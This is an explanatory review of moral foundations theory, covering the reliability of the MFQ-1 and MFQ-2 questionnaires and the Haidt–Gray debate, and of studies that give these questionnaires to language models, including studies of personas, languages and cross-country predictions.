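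The same problem can arise within a country. Zakharin and Bates cite a comparison of Black and White Americans in which the items did not have equal baselines, so a difference in the groups' average scores might not reflect a difference in moral concern.

Blankenship and colleagues found a related problem with wording. They randomly assigned people to see versions of the items with absolute words such as "always" or milder phrases such as "there are times". Among people less inclined to treat moral rules as absolute, average agreement with the care and fairness items was 4.36 out of 6 in the absolute version and 4.82 in the milder one. The wording made no clear difference for people who strongly favoured absolute rules, or for the binding items (loyalty, authority and purity). Absolute wording can therefore change a person's moral profile by lowering their care and fairness scores but not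 the others.

### What MFQ-2 repaired

MFQ-2 fixes several of these faults. In the sample of 840 Americans and Indians, the care and fairness scales of MFQ-1 had alphas of only 0.66 and 0.64. When Atari and colleagues tested MFQ-2 in 19 populations, every scale had an average omega above 0.8. Omega is a reliability index similar to alpha, but it allows some items to track a trait better than others.

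Splitting fairness into equality and proportionality also worked. Support for equality, such as equal incomes, and support for proportionality, such as rewarding hard work, correlated at only 0.21 on average. The correlation ranged from about zero in Belgium to 0.47 in the United Arab Emirates.

The table compares the six scales. A weak item is one whose loading on its own foundation is below 0.30, a conventional minimum. The last column gives the percentage of item baselines that differed between populations, and the researchers treated up to 25% as acceptable.

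| Foundation | Average reliability | Weak items (of 6) | Differing baselines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 0.90 | 0 | 5.3% |
| Equality | 0.89 | 0 | 21.9% |
| Proportionality | 0.83 | 2 | 11.4% |
| Loyalty | 0.89 | 2 | 24.6% |
| Authority | 0.86 | 0 | 16.7% |
| Purity | 0.82 | 3 | 39.5% |

Purity is the only foundation that fails the 25% test, and Atari and colleagues advise caution when comparing its averages between countries. Loyalty narrowly passes, at 24.6%. The 25% limit is a rule of thumb, so such a small difference is not a good reason to trust one scale completely and distrust another.

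The purity items also don't measure a single thing very well. The two about chastity and virginity have loadings of 0.84 and 0.79, and the one about an acquaintance's harmless fetish has 0.48. The other three are between 0.21 and 0.29, and one of these, about treating the body as a temple, is more closely related to authority than to purity. So the factor that MFQ-2 calls purity is mostly about sex. Loyalty has a similar problem. Its three strongest items are all about one's country, while an item about the loyalty of a sports team's members has a loading of 0.10. This looks a lot like the division between country and clan that Zakharin and Bates found in MFQ-1.

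The overall fit is harder to judge. When Atari and colleagues allowed items to be related to more than one foundation, the six-factor model had a CFI of 0.979. In a confirmatory analysis across all 19 populations, the CFI was 0.896. They call this a good fit, but it is below the 0.95 that critics had demanded of MFQ-1. MFQ-2 is a clear improvement and the better choice for measuring moral foundations, but it has not shown that purity is a single concern.

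### Weirdness and severity

To show that the moral foundations involve separate mental processes, researchers need to find that people judge different kinds of wrong in different ways. Better questionnaires could not show that the processes are separate.

In 2011, Liane Young and Rebecca Saxe appeared to find that intentions matter less in judgments of purity than in judgments of harm. People condemned intentional murder much more than accidental killing, but the gap between intentional and accidental incest was smaller. Young and Saxe concluded that people think differently about sex and violence. If they were right, that would be a problem for Gray, whose template always includes an intentional agent.

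Schein and Gray (2018), in *The Theory of Dyadic Morality*, reply that people simply consider murder worse than incest. Suppose people give intentional murder 8 points for wrongness and intentional incest 4, and take off three quarters of the points if the act was an accident. Murder then drops by 6 points and incest by only 3, so intention seems to matter twice as much for murder, even though people applied the same rule to both. A fair test would compare a harmful act and an impure act that people consider equally wrong.

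Kurt Gray and Jonathan Keeney made a broader version of this criticism in *Impure, or Just Weird?* (2015). They argued that the purity stories in earlier studies, such as one about a man who masturbates with a dead chicken, were weirder and less severe than the harm stories, which were about things like murder. According to the SPSP article, the differences between harm and purity disappeared when Gray and Keeney used more naturalistic stories that controlled for weirdness and severity. The article adds that anger and disgust overlap too much to indicate two separate processes.

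The criticism is strong against any study that compares murder with the chicken, but it is weaker as evidence that purity has no process of its own. An act may seem weird partly because it seems degrading, so choosing equally weird stories would remove some of what purity is supposed to add. The severity argument also works against Gray's evidence. If researchers must control for how wrong acts are before claiming that harm and purity differ, they should do the same before using a correlation of 0.87 to claim that the two are alike.

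Jesse Graham published a reply in 2015, and Gray and Keeney responded that they had disconfirmed moral foundations theory "on its own terms". Much of the disagreement is about what the theory claims. Haidt wrote in *The Righteous Mind* that modules are "like little switches in the brains of all animals", and he compared the foundations to taste buds. Schein and Gray take this to mean that each foundation responds to its own kind of act and produces its own kind of judgment. On that reading, people should judge a man who masturbates to a picture of his sister to be impure but not harmful, and it is evidence against the theory if they see harm in what he does.

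In a later article for SPSP, Haidt, Graham and Peter Ditto say that they never held this view. They had adopted the weaker idea of modules in 2007, years before the dispute, and it easily allows an act to seem both harmful and degrading. They are right that they did not invent the weaker version to escape Gray's criticism, though Haidt's metaphors of switches and taste buds encouraged the stronger reading.

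Schein and Gray object that weak modularity can't be falsified and gives only the illusion of an explanation. This objection is too strong for moral foundations theory as a whole, which also includes claims about child development and culture. But it is hard to say what result in an experiment on moral judgment would count against weak modules.

### Looking in the brain

Brain imaging is another way to look for separate processes. In *Moral foundations elicit shared and dissociable cortical activation modulated by political ideology* (2023), Hopp, Amir and colleagues scanned 64 people while they judged short stories about violations of different foundations and of ordinary conventions.

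They analysed the scans in two ways. First, they looked at which regions were more active overall. Violations of the foundations reliably activated regions that people use to think about other people's minds more than breaches of convention did. This is roughly what Gray would expect, but it is weak support for him because most rival theories also give intention a role.

The researchers then used a machine-learning algorithm to analyze detailed patterns of brain activity. It could reliably identify which foundation a person was judging, according to UC Santa Barbara, where Frederic Hopp led the study as a doctoral student. Hopp takes this to mean that the foundations produce distinct brain activity, and says that monism and pluralism need not exclude each other.

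The patterns show that the brain responds differently to different kinds of story, but not why. Stories about purity usually contain something physically disgusting, while stories about authority contain bosses, parents or teachers. An algorithm could learn to recognize these subjects without detecting any difference in how people make moral judgments. It could probably also distinguish stories about murder from stories about theft, which aren't considered separate foundations. To rule out the possibility that the algorithm only recognizes subjects, researchers could test it on subjects it wasn't trained on, for example by training it on stories about bodily impurity and testing it on stories about blasphemy.

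Chen et al. (2025) give another reason for caution. They scanned people who were watching a full-length film with no task to perform, and divided the film's moral content into virtue, vice, hierarchy and rebellion. These four categories also had markedly different patterns of brain activity, though they shared some regions. Researchers can therefore find a distinct pattern for each category even when they start from a list other than Haidt's.

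Graham and colleagues did not expect each foundation to have a distinct brain pattern, so it would be inconsistent to disregard scans that fail to find such patterns but count scans that find them as strong support.

### Predicting moral opinions

Haidt's group has always relied heavily on political differences as evidence that the foundations are useful. American liberals score slightly higher than conservatives on care and fairness in MFQ-1, while conservatives score higher on loyalty, authority and purity. Atari and colleagues also cite a 2012 study in which MFQ-1 scores predicted people's positions on "culture war" issues, even after the researchers controlled for ideology, age, gender, religious attendance and interest in politics. MFQ-2 predicts more than MFQ-1 does.

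This is real predictive power, and any measure of perceived harm would have to match it. But some of it may come from overlap in content, since people who call chastity an important virtue are likely to disapprove of casual sex. The direction of cause is also uncertain. Zakharin and Bates cite an experiment in which people's agreement with MFQ-1 items changed when researchers added cues about political parties. They also cite longer-term research suggesting that the scores reflect political attitudes rather than cause them, and a meta-analysis that found almost no correlation between foundation scores and political orientation in Black samples.

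None of this distinguishes Haidt's theory from Gray's unless researchers also measure perceived harm. Gray explains political differences as differences in perceived harm. If he is right, a purity score should add little once researchers know how much harm each person sees.

In *The Unifying Moral Dyad* (2015), Schein and Gray went further and argued that the political differences were small. They ran seven experiments with tasks such as rating the immorality of short stories about harm, unfairness, disobedience, disloyalty and impurity. Liberals and conservatives differed significantly in only 12% of the analyses. Schein and Gray suggest that earlier studies exaggerated the difference by defining purity in terms of religion and sex. They argue that liberals would have looked like the ones who care about purity if researchers had asked about organic food or vaccines instead.

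MFQ-2 contains an item of that kind, about preferring natural medicines to chemically identical artificial ones. It loads 0.25 on purity and 0.23 on equality, so it hardly belongs with the items on chastity and virginity. So Schein and Gray are right that the choice of items matters. But the weak loading also suggests that a liberal who avoids artificial medicines and a conservative who admires virginity may not share a concern.

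Haidt, Graham and Ditto replied to these experiments by accusing Gray's group of advertising a strong claim about harm but testing a weak one. They illustrated the charge with the then-recent news that Volkswagen had programmed its diesel cars to behave differently during emissions tests.

Their most damaging criticisms are about the experiments. Each sample had only 79 to 111 people. With 100 people in two equal groups, researchers have an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is about 0.56 standard deviations or larger. Many real political differences are smaller than that, so failing to detect a difference doesn't show that none exists. About 5% of the analyses should have reached significance by chance even if liberals and conservatives were identical, but the fact that only 12% did doesn't prove that the two groups agree.

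Schein and Gray also divided participants into liberals and everyone else, so their "conservatives" included moderates and people with no clear politics. Suppose conservatives differ from liberals by 0.6 standard deviations and moderates differ from liberals by 0.3. If half of the "conservatives" are moderates, the average difference falls to 0.45, and with 100 participants the chance of detecting it falls from about 85% to about 60%. Schein and Gray cited *The Righteous Mind* as a precedent for this grouping, but Haidt and his colleagues say that Schein and Gray could not identify the passage they meant.

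The reply adds that fairness kept appearing in these experiments as a concern that could not be reduced to harm. The critics are right that the 2015 experiments don't show that liberals and conservatives judge alike, but their criticisms don't show that the differences come from separate foundations.

### Who seems vulnerable

Haidt, Graham and Ditto also pointed out that Gray's explanation, that conservatives condemn more acts because they see more harm in them, leaves open why they see harm where liberals don't. Womick and colleagues attribute this difference to "assumptions of vulnerability", which are beliefs about who is especially likely to suffer harm and mistreatment.

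According to twelve studies, liberals tend to divide the world into vulnerable groups and invulnerable oppressors, whereas conservatives see vulnerability as more individual and more evenly spread. For example, two people might agree that mistreating the vulnerable is wrong but disagree about policing, because one sees the suspect as vulnerable and the other thinks the officer is just as vulnerable.

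These assumptions predicted implicit attitudes and charitable behaviour as well as moral judgments. When Womick and colleagues changed the assumptions experimentally, people's moral evaluations changed too. Their work is an important improvement on the 2015 experiments because it explains political disagreement instead of minimizing it, and provides causal evidence.

Womick and colleagues conclude that moral disagreement comes from different understandings of harm rather than different foundations. Their results support this only in part, since assumptions of vulnerability were only "usually better" than the foundations at predicting judgments. Comparisons like this also favour whichever measure is more reliable and closer in content to the judgments being predicted. A question about how vulnerable immigrants are, for example, has an obvious advantage over one about respect for authority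 in predicting judgments about immigration.

A deeper problem is that beliefs about two of the four groups of possible victims, the powerful and the divine, may be hard to separate from Haidt's foundations. Someone who thinks that God or sacred things are easily harmed is likely to score high on purity, and someone who worries about mistreatment of the powerful may well score high on authority. Haidt could say that Womick and colleagues have measured his foundations again under other names, while Gray could say that the foundations were always beliefs about victims. To decide between them, researchers would need people who score high on one measure and low on the other, such as someone who reveres the sacred but thinks that nothing a human does could harm it. Gray's theory predicts that this person would not condemn private blasphemy unless they saw another victim, whereas Haidt's allows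 them to condemn it strongly.

The experiments that changed people's assumptions about vulnerability don't resolve this either. They show that making a target seem more vulnerable can affect moral judgment, which Haidt would expect because care is one of his foundations. They would be stronger evidence against him if people also stopped objecting to blasphemy when the divine was made to seem invulnerable.

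### What both sides accept

The two sides have moved closer together than their titles and metaphors suggest. Haidt, Graham and Ditto agree that people judge acts in terms of harm more often than any other foundation, certainly in Western cultures and perhaps in more traditional ones. They admit that they sometimes gave the impression in earlier writing that all the foundations matter equally in everyday life. They also accept that dyadic completion happens.

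Schein and Gray accept that the link between harm and immorality may have exceptions, and that feelings such as disgust can strengthen condemnation. They also endorse all four claims that Graham and colleagues use to define moral foundations theory, including pluralism.

Schein and Gray, however, mean something different by pluralism than Haidt and his colleagues do. Schein and Gray think morality is plural because people moralize many different values, including purity and loyalty, by connecting them with harm. Haidt's group thinks it is plural because some concerns can lead people to condemn an act independently of harm.

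## Language models answering moral foundations questionnaires

Researchers who test the moral views of language models often use the instruments of moral foundations theory. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review of psychological tests of models, lists MFQ-1, MFQ-2 and the Moral Foundations Vignettes as the main ones, along with a dictionary of moral words. Psychologists designed the questionnaires and vignettes for people, who answer them once. A model can answer the same item a thousand times with no record of its earlier answers, and it can answer as a different character each time. Researchers therefore have to make choices that affect the scores and don't arise with human respondents.

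### From prompt to score

Costa, Alves and Vicente (2025), in *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models*, gave 15 models MFQ-1 in a fairly typical way. For each item in the relevance part, they asked the model how relevant a consideration was to its thinking about right and wrong, listed what the numbers from 0 to 5 meant, and told it to give a number first and then its reasoning. They sent each of the 30 items in a separate conversation so that earlier answers could not influence later ones.

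The same prompt can produce different numbers because a language model picks each token of its reply partly at random. A setting called *temperature* controls how random the choice is. Costa and colleagues set it low, at 0.1, and asked each question ten times.

Some models let researchers skip the repetition, because they can read the probability of each possible rating directly. On a scale from 1 to 6, where p₁ is the probability of answering "1" and so on, the score for an item is

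1·p₁ + 2·p₂ + 3·p₃ + 4·p₄ + 5·p₅ + 6·p₆

A model that gives "4" a probability of 70%, "5" a probability of 20% and "3" a probability of 10% scores 4.1. Andersen and Dichas (2026), in *Steering LLMs' Responses Towards Moral Foundations on the Norwegian MFQ-30*, used this probability-weighted average with a Norwegian translation of MFQ-1 and six fairly small models that anyone can download. Even with this method, one model trained for Norwegian almost always answered "1" until the prompt ended with "Svar:", the Norwegian for "Answer:".

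Models also refuse to answer, or answer in a form that a program can't read. Nunes, Almeida and colleagues (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Moral Hypocrites?*, began with four models and dropped two. Llama 2's wordy answers exceeded the length limit, and only three of Gemini Pro's 200 attempts were usable. Costa and colleagues repeated any question that failed. If a model still gave no rating for some item while playing a particular character, they left that character out of the model's results. This could bias the results if models refuse mainly when playing offensive characters, who are likely to change the answers most.

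A model may give a readable answer that has little to do with the question. In the human sample, 92.2% of the Norwegians passed a check based on MFQ-1's two unscored attention items. Only three of Andersen and Dichas's six models passed at least as often. The other three gave much the same rating whatever the item was about. This put their average scores close to the human averages, so someone who looked only at the averages could have mistaken them for the most humanlike of the six.

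Andersen and Dichas also reversed the scale, so that 1 became the highest rating. The probability that the model Qwen3-8B would pass the check then fell from 99% to about 30%, apparently because it was responding more to the digits than to the words attached to them. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found a similar weakness in other moral tests, where relabelling the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" shifted the answers.

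Finally, a score means little without people to compare it with. Andersen and Dichas used 1,282 Norwegians and measured each model's distance from their average. For a single foundation, the squared distance is

d² = (model's score − human average)² / human variance

so a gap counts for less where people themselves differ a lot. The version for all five foundations also allows for the correlations between them. When Andersen and Dichas averaged over both directions of the scale, the distance was 3.65 for Google's Gemma 4 and 6.26 for the larger Qwen3-14B.

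Individual respondents also differ from their group's average, and with five foundations their mean d² is almost exactly 5. Gemma 4 is therefore closer to the average Norwegian than a typical Norwegian is, even though its care and fairness scores are both about six points above the human averages on a scale from 6 to 36. A small distance means that a model's profile is unremarkable, which is not enough to show that the model judges as people do.

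### GPT-3 and its contemporaries

The earliest studies are now mostly of historical interest. Kirgis (2025), in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, cites a 2022 paper by Fraser and colleagues on Delphi, an AI system that gave verdicts on everyday moral situations. Abdulhai, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023), in *Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, gave MFQ-1 to OpenAI's GPT-3 and Google's PaLM. They found the scores fairly stable, but they could write prompts that made a model answer like a liberal or a conservative, or emphasize one foundation over the others.

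Without such prompts, GPT-3 tended to answer like conservative people, according to Nunes and colleagues' summary of the result. Pellert and colleagues (2024), in *AI Psychometrics*, also found that models put more weight on authority, loyalty and purity than politically moderate Americans did. Later models mostly lean liberal, so "conservative" and "liberal" have both been reasonable summaries of the evidence on language models within about two years.

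### Are models moral hypocrites?

Nunes and colleagues compared models' MFQ-1 scores with their ratings of 68 of the Moral Foundations Vignettes to test whether the models' general statements about values match their judgments of particular acts. They called a mismatch hypocrisy. For example, a person who says that fairness matters a great deal should object to an athlete who takes a shortcut to win a marathon.

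They ran GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 200 times each. In each run, the model completed both tests in one conversation, with the questionnaire first in half the runs and the vignettes first in the other half. After removing unusable runs, they had 158 from Claude and more than 180 from GPT-4. They then treated each run as if it were one human participant and measured how well the questionnaire scores predicted the vignette ratings.

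Among people, MFQ-1 scores explained between 17% and 38% of the variation in ratings, depending on the kind of vignette. Among runs of the models, the scores explained less than 8% in most cases and about 10% at most. Nunes and colleagues concluded that both models were hypocrites.

The statistics don't support that conclusion, because runs of one model don't differ in the way that people do. If one woman with perfectly fixed values took both tests 200 times, her scores would vary only because she was sometimes tired or misread a word, and a slip on the questionnaire wouldn't predict a slip on the vignettes. Her questionnaire scores would explain almost none of the variation in her vignette ratings, so she would count as a hypocrite even though her values never changed. The human figure of 17% to 38% comes from real differences between people, such as those between a churchgoer and an atheist.

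The low figures do show that a fresh run doesn't create a new individual with values of its own. Claude's results suggest the same. Its purity score was the only questionnaire score that clearly predicted its vignette ratings, and it did so for every kind of violation, including unfairness and cruelty. That looks more like a slight tendency to give high numbers throughout some conversations than a concern with purity.

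A proper test of hypocrisy would compare many models. If those with low loyalty scores were no more lenient than the others about disloyal acts, their general statements would be a poor guide to their judgments. Even that mismatch might not be a fault in the models, because the purity items in MFQ-1 include questions about God and chastity, while the purity vignettes all describe physically disgusting acts. A respondent could consistently care about one and not the other.

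The MoralBench benchmark (Ji and colleagues, 2024) also combines the questionnaire with the vignettes. It scores models by how far they deviate from human answers, which treats the average human answer as correct and would mark a model down for agreeing with a minority. Oliver, Crawley and colleagues (2026) report in *Mapping the Moral Foundations of Machines* that neither the questionnaire nor the vignettes predicted how models chose between moral statements in MoralBench. This is more direct evidence of inconsistency than a comparison between runs.

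### Where the binding foundations come out low

The claim that language models neglect loyalty, authority and purity is partly right. Its accuracy depends on the model, the test, and whether the model's scores for these foundations are compared with people's scores or with its own scores for care and fairness.

The table shows average MFQ-1 scores on a scale from 0 to 5. Costa and colleagues obtained the models' scores without assigning the models a character. The last row shows the scores of the Norwegian human sample, converted to the same scale.

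| | Care | Fairness | Loyalty | Authority | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 15 models | 4.11 | 4.41 | 2.53 | 2.55 | 1.95 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.25 | 4.55 | 1.42 | 1.60 | 0.98 |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 3.85 | 3.95 | 3.65 | 3.13 | 3.52 |
| 1,282 Norwegians | 3.45 | 3.50 | 2.60 | 2.67 | 2.33 |

On average, the models' scores for loyalty and authority are about the same as the Norwegians', and their purity score is only 0.38 lower. They differ more on care and fairness, scoring 0.66 and 0.91 higher. A comparison with moderate Americans, who average about 2.7 for loyalty, 2.1 for purity and 3.4 for fairness on the same scale, would give similar results. So the typical model in this group endorses care and fairness unusually strongly, which makes its scores for the binding foundations look low by comparison, though they are not unusually low in themselves.

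Individual models differ widely from the average, however. GPT-4.1 scores far below both groups of people on all three binding foundations, while GPT-4.1 Nano, the smallest version of the same model, scores well above them. Nano's scores for all five foundations are fairly close together, so it may just agree with most of the statements it is given. GPT-4o Mini also has a high purity score, at 3.32.

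Qwen3-14B is another exception. In Andersen and Dichas's study, it scored 26.7 for purity on the scale from 6 to 36, compared with 20.0 for the Norwegians, and it passed the attention check in both directions of the scale. Gemma 4's scores were close to the Norwegians' on all three binding foundations.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored exactly 2.00 on care, with a standard error of zero, and 2.50 on purity. The model probably gave few usable ratings or repeated a noncommittal one, so the care score shouldn't count as evidence about Claude's values, even though, taken literally, it makes Claude the model least concerned about suffering.

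The vignettes give a different ranking of the foundations. Kirgis gave 116 of them to 21 models from six companies and compared the ratings with those of the Americans in the original study. On average, the models rated violations of care, fairness and liberty as more wrong than people did, and violations of loyalty, authority and purity as less wrong. The gap was widest for loyalty, especially among OpenAI's models. The models still ranked the foundations by severity in roughly the same order as people did.

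Oliver and colleagues also found that loyalty scored lowest. They gave 90 vignettes to six models, including GPT-4, Claude, DeepSeek V-3 and Mistral. On a scale from 0 ("not at all wrong") to 4 ("extremely wrong"), the models' average rating was 2.86 for unfair acts and 1.50 for disloyal ones. Individual models' averages for acts that violate purity ranged from 2.36 to 2.92. Mistral's averages were nearly equal for purity violations (2.74) and unfair acts (2.75).

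Most models score lowest on purity on the questionnaire but not on the vignettes, most likely because the two tests differ in content. A model can fail to agree that chastity is a virtue and still rate it as very wrong for a man to have sex with a frozen chicken, one of the acts in the vignettes. The claim that a model scores low on purity is therefore incomplete without the name of the test.

Disloyal acts may get low ratings for a similar reason. In one loyalty vignette, an employee jokes with competitors about how badly his company did last year. Kirgis suggests that such stories often set loyalty against honesty, which developers train models to value. A researcher could test this hypothesis by writing loyalty stories in which the disloyal person also lies.

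Kirgis claims that the larger and more capable models from nearly every company are further from the human average than the smaller ones, because they give less weight to loyalty and authority and more to care, fairness and liberty. Costa and colleagues' scores fit this claim for some model families. From GPT-4.1 Nano to Mini to the full GPT-4.1, purity falls from 3.52 to 1.37 to 0.98, and loyalty from 3.65 to 2.57 to 1.42. But Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash has a purity score of 1.97, more than twice the 0.83 of its smaller version. Better models have since replaced most of those in these studies, so it is unclear whether the trend has continued.

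### Changing the character or the language

A model without instructions answers as the assistant its developer trained it to be. Researchers can give it a *persona* instead, a short description of someone to play. Costa and colleagues used 100 personas, which with 30 items and ten repetitions came to 30,000 questions per model. They separated two kinds of change:

- **Robustness** is about repeated answers by the same persona. It equals 1 divided by the average standard deviation of those answers, so a model that always gives the same rating is extremely robust.
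- **Susceptibility** is about differences between personas. For each item, it is the standard deviation of the personas' average ratings, and the researchers then average over the items.

Robustness was about 108 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 but only 3.3 for DeepSeek V3, which correspond to standard deviations of about 0.01 and 0.31 points on the 0-to-5 scale. Differences between companies explained 96% of the variation in robustness (on a logarithmic scale), while model size made no systematic difference. Susceptibility varied much less, from 0.66 for GPT-4o Mini to 1.04 for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

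Costa and colleagues infer that robustness comes mainly from a model's later training as an assistant, and susceptibility from its initial training on text. The results fit this explanation, but companies differ in many other ways, and nobody varied the training to test it. Robustness also depends on temperature, because as temperature approaches zero, any model's answers stop varying and its robustness grows without limit.

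Even the least robust models changed their answers less between repetitions than between personas. Researchers can therefore change the purity score greatly by choosing a different persona. Averaged over the models, the score was 1.95 without a persona, 4.40 with one persona and 1.02 with another. The persona that raised purity to 4.40 also raised authority from 2.55 to 4.58.

Andersen and Dichas wrote two personas to match the theory. One cares deeply that nobody suffers needlessly, and the other values loyalty, tradition and respect for institutions. They added how much the binding scores rose to how much the care and fairness scores fell when a model switched from the first persona to the second. Out of a possible 60 points, the total was between 20 and 33 for the three models that had passed the attention check. It was under 2 for two of the three that had failed, and those two had hardly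 been responding to the items.

A brief description of an ordinary Norwegian brought the three attentive models 44% to 77% closer to the human average. Andersen and Dichas call the description neutral, and it contained no survey results, but it told the model that it had a "moderate" moral outlook typical of Norwegians. The models' care and fairness scores had been too extreme, so an instruction to be moderate could explain much of the improvement even if the models knew nothing about Norway. Andersen and Dichas also wrote a version without that phrase, and comparing the two would help separate the effect of the instruction from the effect of knowledge about Norway.

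When the scale was reversed, the same persona raised Qwen3-8B's probability of passing the attention check from about 30% to about 98%. Without the persona, the model was barely answering that version of the questionnaire. It is partly a matter of definition whether the scores with or without the persona represent the model's morality.

Aksoy (2024), in *Whose Morality Do They Speak?*, gave the questionnaire to four models in eight languages, 100 times for each combination of model and language, and found that the models' moral profiles varied with the language. The paper reports using the 36-item MFQ-2 but describes some answers as ratings of an item's relevance to moral values. Only MFQ-1 includes such ratings, so it is unclear exactly what the models had to do.

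*One Model, Many Morals* (2025) also reports that models' profiles changed with the language of the prompt. Purity stood out in Hindi, for instance, while scores in Chinese were fairly high for all five foundations. These differences might reflect different morals in the texts in each language. They might also reflect translation, since people's answers can also shift when an item's wording changes slightly. The study uses the scores as a supplementary check and relies mainly on how models decide particular cases.

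### Answering for other countries

Some social scientists have proposed using language models in place of human participants. For this purpose, a model has to predict how people would answer, whatever its own values are.

Münker (2025), in *Cultural Bias in Large Language Models*, asked six open models to answer the Moral Foundations Questionnaire-2 (MFQ-2) as people from 19 countries, and collected 50 sets of answers for each combination of model and country. The paper says the questionnaire covers liberty and treats fairness as a single foundation, but the published MFQ-2 does neither. The appendix reproduces the 36 genuine items, so the mistake seems to be only in the description.

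Münker concludes that models flatten moral differences between cultures and represent Western countries better than others. The paper's figures give only partial support to the first claim and contradict the second:

- Mistral 7B's answers did not differ reliably between countries on 34 of the 36 items. For Qwen 2.5 7B, the number was only two. One model ignored the country almost completely, and the other nearly always responded to it, though not necessarily in the right direction.
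- The average gap between models and people was 1.57 for the five European countries and 1.42 for the five African ones. South Africa had the smallest gap of all 19 countries and Japan by far the largest.

The sizes of these gaps are also hard to interpret. Münker calls them mean absolute differences, but several exceed 4, which is the largest difference possible on a scale from 1 to 5. Münker must have calculated something else, perhaps a total over several foundations.

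In 2026, Aliah Zewail, Alexandra Figueroa, Jesse Graham and Mohammad Atari published a much larger study, *Moral Stereotyping in Large Language Models*, in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. They asked models to estimate how the average person in each of 48 countries would answer, then compared the estimates with the answers of 90,802 people. Graham and Atari helped to create the questionnaires of moral foundations theory, so they know the instrument well but also have an interest in its usefulness.

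*Scientists tested AI's moral compass* (Dolan, 2026) reports that the main analysis used 103,680 answers from versions of GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, with each question repeated ten times. The survey's six foundations and its scale from 1 to 5 match MFQ-2. The number of answers is also consistent with MFQ-2, since 36 items asked ten times for each of 48 countries give 17,280 answers, and 103,680 is six times that.

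The models overestimated the overall moral concern of people in the United States, Canada and Australia, and underestimated it in countries such as Nigeria, Morocco and Indonesia. They tended to overestimate care and underestimate purity. The errors were largest for the Middle East and sub-Saharan Africa, whereas Münker found relatively small gaps for African countries. The studies used different models and instructions, so their results don't directly contradict each other, but it is not yet safe to generalize that models understand Africans' morality badly.

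The errors for care and purity could have arisen if the models started from their own usual profile of high care and low purity and adjusted it too little for each country. But the models also overestimated authority in Western countries, which doesn't fit this explanation. Atari suspects both the training text and the process of making models suitable as chatbots as causes.

Zewail and her colleagues tested whether the use of English explained the models' errors. They surveyed another 4,666 people in nine non-English-speaking countries and questioned the models in the local languages, but the models still underestimated non-Western moral concern. The researchers found the same pattern with a questionnaire based on morality-as-cooperation, in a dataset covering 63 countries, so the problem is not limited to Haidt's list of foundations.

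These results are more secure in one respect than scores for a model's own morality. MFQ-2 purity scores are risky to compare between countries, but a model's prediction of how Moroccans answer an item can be checked against their answers, whatever the item measures. The main weakness is that the human sample was recruited online. The researchers adjusted it for age and sex, but Moroccans who complete online surveys may still be unusually educated and well connected. If they care less about purity than other Moroccans, the models' true errors are even larger than the measured ones.

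UMass Amherst's *Aliah Zewail Co-authors New Research on Moral Stereotyping in Large Language Models* (2026) quotes Zewail's conclusion that social scientists should not replace human participants with language models. That is good advice for the older models in the study, especially for countries with no survey to check the answers against. But it is little evidence of how the same models judge when they answer for themselves.

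### Do the answers have five parts?

The claim that MFQ-1 measures five foundations is based on how answers vary between people, so researchers looking for the same structure in models first have to decide what to use in place of different people.

The main candidates vary by very different amounts. These are standard deviations on a scale from 0 to 5, calculated from Costa and colleagues' results and the Norwegian survey:

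| What varies | Standard deviation |
|---|---|
| Repeated answers by one persona (per item) | 0.01 to 0.31 |
| Personas played by one model (per item) | 0.66 to 1.04 |
| 15 models without personas (purity score) | 0.79 |
| 1,282 Norwegians (purity score) | 0.83 |

Single items usually vary more than averages of six items, so the upper two rows are not strictly comparable with the lower two. Still, purity scores differ about as much among models from different companies as they do among Norwegians, and far less among repeated runs of one model.

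**Runs of one model** are the worst substitute for a sample of people. If a researcher asks each item in a separate conversation, the random part of one answer can't influence another, so the correlations between items will be about zero whatever the model's values are. Andersen and Dichas acknowledge that this prevented them from testing whether their models reproduced the human pattern. Asking all the items in one conversation allows correlations, but some may arise because the model tends to repeat numbers like those it has already given. Nunes and colleagues found average alphas on MFQ-1 of 0.81 for GPT-4 and 0.46 for Claude 2.1, compared with 0.74 for people. GPT-4's alphas were higher when the questionnaire came before the vignettes, which we wouldn't expect if the alphas reflected only fixed values.

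Repeated runs are useful for a different question, whether a model's judgments are stable. Oliver and colleagues presented their 90 vignettes in five different orders and measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is roughly

variation between stories / (variation between stories + variation between runs)

The correlation was 0.77 for GPT-4, 0.76 for Claude and 0.51 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. These figures may be somewhat too high, since the prompt included an instruction that answers should reflect "consistent" patterns of moral reasoning. The correlation was between 0.60 and 0.90 for the purity stories alone, but between 0.05 and 0.57 for loyalty.

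The correlation between runs can be lower for loyalty than for purity even if the model's ratings are equally consistent, because it also depends on how much the stories differ in severity. Suppose the variance between runs is 0.25 for both foundations. If the purity stories range from mildly odd to appalling, with a variance of 2.25, the correlation is 2.25 / (2.25 + 0.25) = 0.9. If the loyalty stories all seem about equally mild, with a variance of 0.25, the correlation is 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.25) = 0.5.

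Kirgis looked for structure in the ratings across different models, which are a better substitute for different people. Ratings of loyalty, authority and purity violations rose and fell together, much as they do among people. But care and fairness were not strongly related, and care was strongly related to both purity and authority. Kirgis suggests that all the companies train their models to avoid offensive output, which could affect ratings on several foundations at once.

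Kirgis also used principal component analysis, a method that finds the directions in which the models differ most. The main direction was mostly about loyalty. The second separated models that were severe about purity from models that were severe about fairness and liberty. OpenAI's models after GPT-3.5 formed a separate group.

Kirgis takes these patterns as some support for using moral foundations theory on models, but the support is weak. The 21 models come from six companies, and models from the same company share much of their data and training, so they amount to fewer than 21 independent cases. The stories also came already sorted into foundations. If OpenAI trained its models to be relaxed about criticism of employers, that alone could produce a "loyalty" dimension, even if the models didn't differ in their general concern for loyalty.

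Research on questionnaires about other subjects gives reason to doubt that moral foundations scores are meaningful for language models. In *Cognitive phantoms in LLMs through the lens of latent variables* (2024), Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg applied factor analysis to models' answers on two psychological questionnaires. People's answers largely matched the structure that the questionnaires' designers intended. The models' answers had no meaningful structure, and for some models the analysis could not produce an estimate. A model's average score for a trait can therefore look normal even when its answers to the items don't reflect a common trait.

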